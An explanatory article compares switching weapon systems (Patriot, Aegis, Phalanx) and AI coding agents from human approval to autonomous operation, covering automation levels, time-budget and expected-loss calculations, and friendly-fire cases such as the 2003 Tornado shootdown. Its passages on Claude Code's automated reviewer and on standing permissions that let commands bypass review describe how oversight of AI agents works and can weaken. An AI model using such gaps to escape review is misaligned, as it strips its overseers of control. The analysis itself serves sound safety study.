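# Switching AI and weapon systems from human approval to autonomous operation

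## What it means to switch a system from human approval to autonomous operation

When an air-defence crew switches its missile system to automatic, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless somebody stops it. Similarly, a programmer can set a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user, to run commands without approval for each one.

Switching a missile battery to autonomous operation has the same structure as switching a coding agent. Before the switch, the system stops at some point, called a *human gate*, and waits for a person's approval before it does anything consequential. A *mode switch* is the act or setting that lets the system proceed without waiting for approval there. Designers often provide for this with an *override mode*, a setting that lets operators suspend the gate when they think it is too slow or too burdensome.

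Switching a system from human approval to autonomous operation changes what happens when the person does nothing. Under human approval, the system does not act until a person authorises it. Under *supervised autonomy*, it acts unless a person watching it intervenes in time. In *unsupervised operation*, it acts and nobody is in a position to stop it in time. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) makes the same distinction between the first two for the American Patriot air-defence system, which in semi-automatic mode will not fire until an operator authorises it and in automatic mode will fire unless an operator halts it. An operator with a screen and a stop button is not supervising the system if it finishes before anyone could understand what it was about to do.

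### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe these differences by saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in the US directive on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, because it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human on the loop can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention. There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, so the US categories are convenient but do not bind other countries.

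According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The class expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a reader of an American policy document cannot tell from the word "autonomous" whether anyone is supervising the weapon.

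The phrase "in the loop" can also suggest more human control than a system has. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and prioritise targets, and even to time its own shot, provided that an operator decides which targets to engage. A homing missile that needs no guidance after launch can qualify as semi-autonomous.

### Consent and exception

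*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report on airliner cockpits, has its own terms for this distinction. Under *management by consent*, the automation pursues goals the pilot has set but needs approval before it begins a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under *management by exception*, the automation can do everything the mission requires, and does so unless the pilot objects. The report reserves *autonomous operation* for functions that follow the designers' instructions and require no attention from the pilot.

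His example of consent was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. That one approval starts a long series of control movements that nobody approves individually. A gate is needed only before actions that somebody has judged consequential, and much of the argument about gates is over where to put them.

A gate requires a person to agree, while an off switch only lets them object. Billings also noted that the idea of consent can be stretched to cover off switches. One could argue that older airliners automatically damped their side-to-side swing by consent, since the pilots could turn the damping off. But on that reading every machine with an off switch operates by consent, and the distinction disappears.

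*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly favoured management by consent and most often gave control as their reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, and also when the task was not critical. Both opening cases fit these conditions, since the crew has no time to spare and the programmer finds that most approvals are not worth the interruption. The survey recorded stated preferences, which may differ from what pilots do in the air. It also found that automation had at some time surprised 78.2% of respondents.

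### Levels of automation

A finer scale comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how operators and computers might divide the work of searching for and handling objects underwater, and its ranking of the possible divisions became a standard reference. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the simplified version with ten levels, which map roughly onto the terms used here.

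| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, shortens the list, or recommends one | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Human gate |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | Supervised autonomy |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Can at best stop the next action |
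| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only on request or at its own discretion | Unsupervised, for practical purposes |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Unsupervised operation |

Inagaki places the boundary of human authority between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the person has the final word, and from level 6 upwards the person may not have it. A mode switch moves the system across that boundary, to level 6 or any level above it.

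There can be good reasons to switch from human approval to autonomous operation. Inagaki describes a computer simulation, run with two colleagues, of an emergency procedure for shutting a coolant pipe at a nuclear power plant. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under varying assumptions about how reliable the operators and the automation were. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator, so level 5, which requires human approval, was best on neither measure. However, the steps of the procedure were set beforehand, and the result would not apply to a task in which the hard part is knowing what one is looking at.

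A single number for a system's level of automation can hide which parts of a task are automated. In a 2000 refinement that Inagaki adopts, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level. The collision-avoidance system in airliners detects another aircraft, works out the danger and tells the pilot to climb, but it cannot move the aircraft itself. In one mode of the American naval defence system Aegis, the weapon process runs automatically, but an operator has to press the fire button. In both cases a person takes the last step by approving a conclusion that the machine reached alone.

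### Who, when, how much and until when

Two switches to the same level of autonomy can differ in who starts them, when someone decides on them, what they cover and how they end.

The operator makes the switch in both of the opening examples. A commander can order it for a whole unit. A vendor can make it for many users at once by changing a default. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14, new sessions of its coding agent on several subscription plans would start with an *automated reviewer*, a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Users who had already set a default kept it. An outsider who gains control of the settings can also make the switch, without anyone's agreement.

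The machine may also initiate the switch itself. Inagaki cites a system in combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but it takes over and flies the recovery if the pilot does not respond. Human-factors researchers have long disagreed about whether machines should have this power. Billings and others held that only the human operator should decide when a function changes hands. William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes on the other side, wrote in 1988 that the machine may sometimes have to act first, because people who badly need help have little attention left to ask for it. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki collects is mixed. In one experiment, participants managed resources more efficiently when they invoked the automation themselves. In others, leaving the choice to people worked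 less well when the workload changed abruptly, and tired participants tended not to engage the automation when they should have. The disagreement comes down to whether operators who need help can still notice that they need it. A machine with the authority to switch itself can also fail, so someone has to monitor that as well.

A crew can decide to switch on the spot, or someone can write a rule beforehand that passes a given function to the machine if a given event occurs. Inagaki distinguishes two forms of such a rule. Under "emergency logic", the automation takes over with no human action. Under "executive logic", the preparations run automatically but a person still makes the final decision. With weapons, the advance decision often takes the form of *pre-delegation*, in which a superior authorizes subordinates or a machine beforehand to use a weapon under stated conditions. Someone who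 decides in advance has more time to think than a crew that may have only seconds but, unlike the crew, has not seen the situation. Most real switches combine advance and on-the-spot decisions, because the operator who selects automatic mode on the day also accepts choices that its designers made years earlier.

A switch may cover a single action, such as one recovery manoeuvre, a class of actions, or everything the system can do. Classes cause trouble because people define them too broadly. The Department of Defense lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A model of tank does not qualify, because nobody could say in advance which tanks the approval would cover. Similarly, the user of a coding agent can give a *standing permission*, a single approval that covers later actions of the same kind. Anthropic regards a standing permission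 to run Python programs as practically equivalent to permission to run any command, because a Python program can issue the other commands itself.

Some switches end when a person takes the function back, as pilots do when they resume navigation for the descent. Others have built-in limits. The US directive, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, requires tests to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else breaks off or obtains further input from the operator. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent runs without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the process terminates instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A switch made by changing a default lasts until somebody changes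 the default again.

Leaving an autonomous mode does not always restore human approval. When a user enters Anthropic's automatic mode, the program suspends the user's broadest standing permissions, which would let commands bypass the reviewer, and it restores them as soon as the user switches to another mode. A programmer who returns to manual approval to regain control may find that the most dangerous class of commands still runs without asking for approval.

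### A gate that nobody examines

Human approval can also stop being a real check without any switch to autonomous operation. Billings warned that consent has to be informed, and that research had not yet shown how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that in his experience the military requirement of "positive human control" had little effect, because decision makers thought little more than a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet it.

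Anthropic tested human approval in its own product. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one *permission prompt*, the agent's request that the user approve an action, with a plainly dangerous command. Every tester had to approve or refuse, so the system still formally required human approval. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

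The company had an interest in the result because it was about to replace these prompts with its automated reviewer. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably harmless. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the kind of command stayed the same and only the number of previous approvals changed. Users of the same program reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, so they can refuse when decisions are larger and less frequent, although they may object to a plan as a matter of taste as well as because it is dangerous.

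## How to tell when there is too little time for human approval

Waiting for human approval does no harm if a person can understand the threat and approve a response before it is too late. The *time budget* is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response still works. For a ship under attack by a low-flying missile, this budget depends mostly on geometry, so anyone can calculate it by hand.

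### How many seconds there are

The curvature of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves until it is fairly close. RF Essentials, a website on radio engineering, gives the greatest distance at which a radar can detect such a target as the sum of two terms, one for the height of the antenna and one for the height of the target:

R = √(2 · k · Rₑ · h_radar) + √(2 · k · Rₑ · h_target)

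Here Rₑ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and k is a correction factor, usually 4/3, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly towards the ground. With the heights in metres and the distance in kilometres, this becomes:

R ≈ 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_target)

For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 306 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 90 seconds. At 1,020 m/s, three times the speed of sound, it takes 27 seconds.

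The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. The radar has to observe the object repeatedly before the computer can establish a *track*, a record of the object's position and heading, and the interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that confirming the track takes 10 seconds, that the interceptor averages 600 m/s, and that it must hit the missile at least 4 km from the ship. The slower missile reaches the 4 km mark 77 seconds after detection. Subtracting 10 seconds for the track and about 7 for the interceptor's flight leaves 60 seconds for a human decision. The faster missile reaches the mark after 23 seconds, which leaves between 6 and 7. The faster missile travels a little over three times as fast but leaves the operator only about a ninth of the time, because confirming the track and flying the interceptor take the same time for both missiles.

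These figures are a best case, since a radar does not always detect a target the moment it clears the horizon. Layers of moist air above the sea can also lengthen or shorten the detection range by several kilometres.

Mounting the radar higher gives defenders more time without changing who decides. Raising it from 20 m to 40 m extends the horizon to about 35 km, which adds 25 seconds against the slower missile and 7 or 8 against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m would have a horizon of about 235 km against the same missile. If it could detect such a small target among the waves, the defenders would have nearly 13 minutes before the slower missile arrived. The time available therefore depends partly on equipment the navy bought years earlier, which a crew under attack cannot change.

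Ballistic missiles can leave more time. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student case study at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) estimated that detecting a launch took 20 seconds. The officer in charge then needed 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the threat, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the interceptor took another 20. The interceptor therefore left after 50 to 100 seconds. The Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes and the Al Hussein for six to seven. These rough figures from open sources suggest that a crew facing a single missile often had time to identify it, although the interceptor also needed time to reach the missile. Automatic mode could save at most the 10 to 60 seconds of human work, because the other steps would still take 40 seconds.

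Civil aviation keeps people in charge even when they have less than a minute to act. According to Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A warning of high ground comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead. Pilots can respond this quickly because they have trained for it and the system gives them a specific instruction, whereas a missile crew has to judge whether a track is hostile. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee the right action. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after one of them descended despite its system's instruction to climb.

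### When one operator faces many threats

The time available can be enough to decide on one missile but not on ten. If several tracks appear together and one operator handles them in turn, the number the operator can decide on is the time remaining divided by the time per track, rounded down. With 60 seconds left and 10 seconds per track, the operator can decide on six, and the seventh decision comes 10 seconds too late. In a *saturation attack*, the attacker exploits this limit by sending more threats at once than the defenders can handle one by one.

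The rate at which tracks arrive matters as well as their total number. An operator who needs 10 seconds per track can keep up indefinitely if a new one appears every 10 seconds. If one appears every 8 seconds, the backlog grows by 2 seconds with each track, and if each decision is due within 60 seconds, the twenty-seventh is the first to be late. A crew in this position may meet its deadlines for more than three minutes, so its early success is poor evidence that it has enough time.

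There are other remedies besides automatic engagement. A second operator doubles the capacity if the two can divide the tracks without confusion. Software can list the most dangerous tracks first, so that the late decisions are about the least urgent ones. An operator could also approve a response to a whole formation at once. This saves the most time, but it makes human approval a weaker safeguard, because the operator doesn't separately check a friendly aircraft that the computer has wrongly placed in the formation. None of these helps much against the faster missile in the example, because a 10-second decision comes too late even when there is only one track.

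### Comparing the expected losses

When time is short, human approval will let some threats through, but automatic operation is not necessarily better because it may shoot at more of the wrong targets. Comparing the two requires measuring missed threats and wrong targets on the same scale.

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, C_M the cost of missing a threat and C_F the cost of a wrongful engagement. The automation correctly engages a share h_A of hostile tracks and wrongly engages a share f_A of the others. The corresponding rates for the human are h_H and f_H, and s is the probability that the human decides in time. The expected loss per track is then:

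Automatic operation: p · C_M · (1 − h_A) + (1 − p) · C_F · f_A

Human approval: p · C_M · (1 − s · h_H) + (1 − p) · C_F · f_H

In each line the first term is the loss from missed threats and the second the loss from wrongful engagements. The factor s appears only in the first term of the human's line, because a late approval is useless against a missile that has already hit, while a late approval against an airliner can still bring it down. Automatic operation is better when its expected loss is smaller, and rearranging gives:

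p · C_M · (h_A − s · h_H) > (1 − p) · C_F · (f_A − f_H)

The left side is what the switch gains by stopping more threats. The right side is what it costs in additional wrongful engagements.

In an example with invented numbers, the human and the automation each recognise 90% of threats (h_A = h_H = 0.9), but the human decides in time in half the cases (s = 0.5). This would happen if twelve tracks appeared at once and the operator had time for six, taken in random order. The automation wrongly engages 2% of harmless tracks and the human 0.5%. If missing a threat is as bad as engaging a harmless track, automatic operation is better when p / (1 − p) exceeds 0.015 / 0.45, or when p is above about 0.03.

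The table gives the expected number of mistakes for 1,000 tracks under these assumptions, with missed threats first and wrongful engagements second.

| Hostile tracks among 1,000 | Automatic operation | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 + 19.8 = 20.8 | 5.5 + 5.0 = 10.5 |
| 32 | 3.2 + 19.4 = 22.6 | 17.6 + 4.8 = 22.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 + 18.0 = 28.0 | 55.0 + 4.5 = 59.5 |

A crew can have far too little time for human approval and still be wrong to switch to automatic operation, because the result also depends on how many tracks are hostile. Switching halves the number of mistakes when there are 100 hostile tracks but doubles it when there are 10. When there are few threats and many friendly aircraft, even a small error rate produces more wrongful engagements than there are threats to stop. The Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 fit this pattern. With only 10 hostile tracks, human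 approval would be better even if the crew never decided in time. The crew would miss all 10 threats and wrongly engage about 5 harmless tracks, making 15 mistakes, compared with 20.8 under automatic operation.

If the human always decides in time (s = 1) and recognition rates are equal, the left side of the inequality is zero, so automatic operation can be better only if it makes fewer wrongful engagements. Coding agents are usually in this position, because the work normally waits for approval and the only loss is time.

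The example's most questionable assumption is that a missed threat and a wrongful engagement do equal harm. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly military aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If a missed threat does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful engagement, the threshold in the example falls from 3% to about 0.03%, or one hostile track in 3,000, and automatic operation is better in almost all situations. The wrongful engagement can just as easily be the more harmful error. If the threat is a small drone that might kill five people at a depot, and the aircraft that might be shot down by mistake is an airliner carrying 200, the threshold rises to 57%, so a crew that uses one setting for both situations will be wrong in one of them.

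The expected-loss rule is a variant of an established method. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion draws on signal detection theory, which treats detection as telling a real signal from noise and separates two errors, missing the signal and raising a false alarm. It requires the probability of each error for the human and for the automation. It also requires the prior probability of a failure, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, which are the same whoever has the task. Whether the criterion favours the person or the machine depends on these numbers. Adding s accounts for the deadline by counting a late decision as a miss. The paper also discusses criteria other than expected value, which matter to a commander who would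 accept a worse average outcome to rule out one particular disaster.

The error rates in such a calculation depend on how rare threats are. A designer can make an automatic detector miss fewer threats by letting it respond to weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that the false-alarm rate rises further when hazards are rare and the designer wants few misses, and that people who hear many false alarms may begin to ignore the real ones. For a system at the human gate, s can therefore fall even when the operator has enough time, because an operator who distrusts the alarms may use that time badly.

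Crews may not reason this way. Bertuccelli asked why Patriot crews left the system in automatic mode when they knew that the radar sometimes displayed targets that did not exist. Signal detection theory predicts that they would demand stronger evidence or trust the system less, but they seemed to do neither. One explanation he considered is that a crew that fears thousands of deaths may knowingly accept the risk to a few pilots. Another is that the crews misjudged how reliable the system was. The inequality can justify the choice under the first explanation but not the second.

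### Who should decide on a runway

Inagaki's work on rejected take-offs is the most careful attempt to determine when authority should pass to the machine. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either take off or stop on the runway. The standard rule uses a speed called V1, calculated for each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is hard to apply because the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to pull back the throttles.

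Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the alert can be false, and the pilot can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The pilot can also hesitate, unsure whether the alert is right. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot had authority with the expected loss when the computer had it.

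The answer depended on speed. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, it depends on the situation. Inagaki concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. This agrees with the expected-loss rule above. At low speed, a moment's hesitation does little harm, so s is close to 1. Near V1, the same hesitation uses up all the available time. However, he proved the result within a model, and it is only as reliable as the probabilities and losses put into it.

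Inagaki also used the model to show that if the pilot is to keep authority throughout, the display has to support the decision directly. A conventional cockpit displays "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message when there is little time to do so. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a plain "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than the conventional one, but people still decided less accurately than when authority could pass between them and the computer. Designers also protect the pilot's attention by keeping the fire bell silent on some aircraft until they have climbed to about 400 feet or until some 25 seconds after V1.

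Training can help too. BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019) reports a Dutch study of high-speed rejected take-offs, in which the rate of accidents and serious incidents fell by 24% after the industry introduced a training aid in 1993. The researchers still thought the rate too high. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the training caused the fall, but it suggests that the time a person needs is not fixed, and that a navy could try to shorten the 10 seconds per track in the missile example before it gives up human approval.

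### Warning a person or acting for them

A machine that detects danger can warn the person or act itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two for a car whose driver has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. The computer has to recognise correctly that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is doing nothing. If these judgements fail independently of each other, automatic braking prevents the accident with probability:

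P(recognises the danger) × P(recognises that the driver is not acting)

The probability that a warning prevents an accident is the probability that automatic braking would prevent it, multiplied by the probability that the driver responds properly in time. That second probability cannot exceed 1, so a warning is never better than automatic braking at preventing accidents. With invented values of 0.95 and 0.98 for the computer and 0.7 for the driver, automatic braking succeeds in 93% of cases and the warning in 65%.

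The same computer makes the same mistakes whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically, but the consequences differ. An unnecessary warning is a nuisance, and too many of them destroy the driver's trust. Unnecessary emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit this one. Automatic braking is therefore better only if the additional accidents it prevents outweigh the harm from unnecessary braking, as in the expected-loss rule.

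Inagaki and Sheridan also noticed that a computer that waits longer before warning the driver can collect more data and will raise fewer false alarms, but leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking has less of this problem because it can wait almost until the last moment. The same should hold for a missile crew. If the system needs no approval, its designers can use the operator's 60 seconds for further radar observations and so reduce f_A. An automatic mode that fires at the first opportunity loses this advantage.

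When there is no time even for a veto, the computer can act at once and announce the action as it begins. Inagaki and two colleagues added this option to the ten-level scale of automation as level 6.5. The announcement gives the person no control over that action, but it makes the machine's behaviour less surprising, which matters if the person has to take over a moment later.

People object more to some automatic interventions than to others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake themselves. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they were trying to make, even though the computer never made a mistake and blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. A compromise is to make the steering wheel stiffer, so that a determined driver can still change lanes.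 This prevents fewer accidents than a complete block because drivers can also push through when they are mistaken.

### What the calculations leave out

All these models depend on error rates, which nobody knows well for weapons. To show with 95% confidence that its system wrongly engages fewer than 0.5% of friendly aircraft, a manufacturer would need about 600 independent trials without an error. The trials would also have to resemble wartime conditions, with damaged equipment and aircraft in unexpected places. Small mistakes in the estimated error rate can greatly change the threshold for switching. In the earlier example, the threshold rises from 3% to 9% if the automation wrongly engages 5% of harmless tracks instead of 2%.

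Errors may also be correlated. Inagaki and Sheridan assumed that the computer's two judgements fail independently, which permits the multiplication but may be false if both rely on the same dirty sensor. Human approval has the same problem. If the radar displays a missile that does not exist, the operator sees it too, and approval adds little protection. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a person and an automatic monitor that watch partly correlated, noisy channels. The pair did not perform best when the alarm threshold was set in the usual way, to give the monitor alone its best balance of detections and false alarms. Human approval is most valuable when the operator has information that the machine lacks, such as a radio call or a report from another radar. Obtaining that information takes time, so approvals given within a few seconds often add the least protection.

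A separate danger is that automation errors can be correlated across tracks. An error rate of 2% can mean occasional, isolated accidents, or it can mean a software fault that misclassifies every aircraft of one type on the same afternoon, in every battery that runs the software. The expected loss is the same in both cases. A government might still reasonably care about the difference, because a crew can stop after one accident but may have no chance to stop after several simultaneous ones.

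The choice between human and machine may be too narrow. Amy Pritchett, a fellow of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, complains in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that aviation still treats autonomy as something that "grabs the controls" while people passively oversee it. She wants designers to plan for teams in which people and machines depend on each other. The expected-loss rule can account for such a team only if someone measures how it performs as a whole, because the separate error rates of the person and the machine do not determine the team's performance.

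An enemy, unlike a failing engine, can choose his attack to exploit the defender's rule, so he partly controls every number in the inequality. He can send cheap decoys to reduce s, or fly his missiles along the routes that friendly aircraft use to raise f_A. If he learns that a crew switches to automatic when more than six tracks appear, he can trigger the switch by sending seven decoys while the defender's own aircraft are returning.

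## How air-defence crews switch to automatic engagement, and what has gone wrong

The American air-defence systems Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can all fire without waiting for an operator's approval, but crews switch them to this mode in different ways. Patriot is a land-based missile system. Aegis controls a warship's radar and weapons, and Phalanx is a shipboard gun that defends against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences.

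### Patriot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew works. According to Bertuccelli, one officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, while an assistant fires the missile and helps with the track information. The battery normally takes its orders from a battalion headquarters.

Long before an attack, programmers give the computer criteria for classifying each tracked object. These include its flight path and whether it answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The crew selects semi-automatic or automatic engagement. Each launcher is also set separately to standby, which prevents it from firing, or ready, which allows it to fire.

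In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve a launch, but the computer still classifies the track without their approval. The officer starts from the symbol that the computer has assigned. He can query the aircraft, check its flight history or consult another source, such as a radar aircraft, if the connection works and there is time. The exact thresholds for classification are not public. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its investigation into Patriot, but the full report is secret.

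In automatic mode, the computer launches by itself after classifying a target. The operator can halt the engagement or abort a missile already in flight but can do little else. Hawley calls the mode mostly "all-or-none" because it gives the operator few chances to correct the computer's reasoning without stopping the engagement.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard needed a person's permission to begin and then ran almost entirely by itself. That was reasonable for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to hit and everyone would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. In terms of the expected-loss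 rule, the Army had moved the mode to airspace where a much smaller share of tracks was hostile.

Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found automatic mode's logic too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The system included it because the logic already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down. The Army took the war as proof that automatic mode worked and made it the normal way to operate.

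### Aegis

Aegis lets operators set narrower permissions for automatic action. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes *doctrine statements*, which define the conditions under which the system acts automatically. These statements can govern the radar, the program that evaluates tracks and the program that controls the weapons.

Suppose, for example, that a statement orders the system to engage any track that approaches from the north below 100 m, flies faster than 250 m/s and does not answer the IFF signal. An airliner at 10,000 m is too high to meet these conditions, so the system leaves it to the crew. A friendly fighter returning low and fast from the north meets all of them if its transponder, the device that answers IFF signals, is broken, so the system engages it.

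A doctrine statement is a form of pre-delegation to a machine, and whoever writes one has to describe the enemy in terms a radar can measure. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires the manuals to cover how crews enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". An Aegis crew can therefore switch modes by changing one rule. The ship might then engage one kind of target automatically and wait for approval for everything else. Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode was too coarse for this.

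A crew can also prevent firing physically. *Weapon Posture 1*, a slide from a Navy officers' course that the Federation of American Scientists has put online, describes a state of readiness in which the crew has installed the ship's mechanical and electrical firing devices. Without them, the ship presumably could not fire even if its software sent the command. The slide covers naval fire-control systems generally. In this posture, the commander may already have allowed automatic tracking and engagement, but the ship cannot fire until operators take further steps, a detail that also matters for Patriot. Automatic engagement can therefore be on for hours before it has any effect, and whoever takes the last step may be thinking only about getting ready.

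These texts explain the mechanism but include no actual doctrine statements, so the public cannot know how broad a range of targets a ship would engage automatically in combat.

### Phalanx

The Navy developed Phalanx in the late 1970s to shoot down anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew controls it from a panel near the gun or one in the combat information centre, where officers direct the ship's fighting. In automatic mode, the gun's computer searches for targets, identifies which one is a threat, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The name "manual mode" is misleading, because the operator fires only after the computer has identified a threat and recommended firing.

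A person can in principle intervene from the panel while the gun is in automatic mode. But the slower missile in the previous section, flying at 306 m/s, covers the last 2 km to the ship in under 7 seconds. With so little time to intervene, the more useful decision for a person is whether to have the gun in automatic mode at all, given what else is in the air nearby.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, strips of reflective material that give a radar a false target. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, a few kilometres away, was set to acquire targets automatically. It fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit Missouri. Nobody died. Both ships' defences had worked as designed. Manual mode might not have prevented this, because the operator would have seen a recommendation to fire at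 the same chaff while a real missile was approaching, but it would have given him a chance to consider Missouri's position before firing.

### The Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2.48 am local time on 23 March, killing both crew members.

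The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The programmers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

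The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no answer. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power could not have answered in that mode either.

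The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, gives three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. If that is right, the crew's minute to decide was only part of the sequence.

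This crew's approval was a weak check on the machine's judgement because they had almost no other information to compare it with. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. They had only the computer's symbol and the unanswered query, and the computer had already used the missing reply in choosing the symbol.

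U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement when it fired, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. The British board included the rules themselves among the contributing factors, because they allowed a crew to classify a friendly aircraft as a missile and shoot it down in self-defence.

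### Which mode the Tornado battery was in

Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ on whether the battery was in automatic mode, partly because of the word "autonomous". The British summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was operating in "autonomous mode". In the summary, the phrase means the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. A battery can be autonomous in this sense while a person approves every launch.

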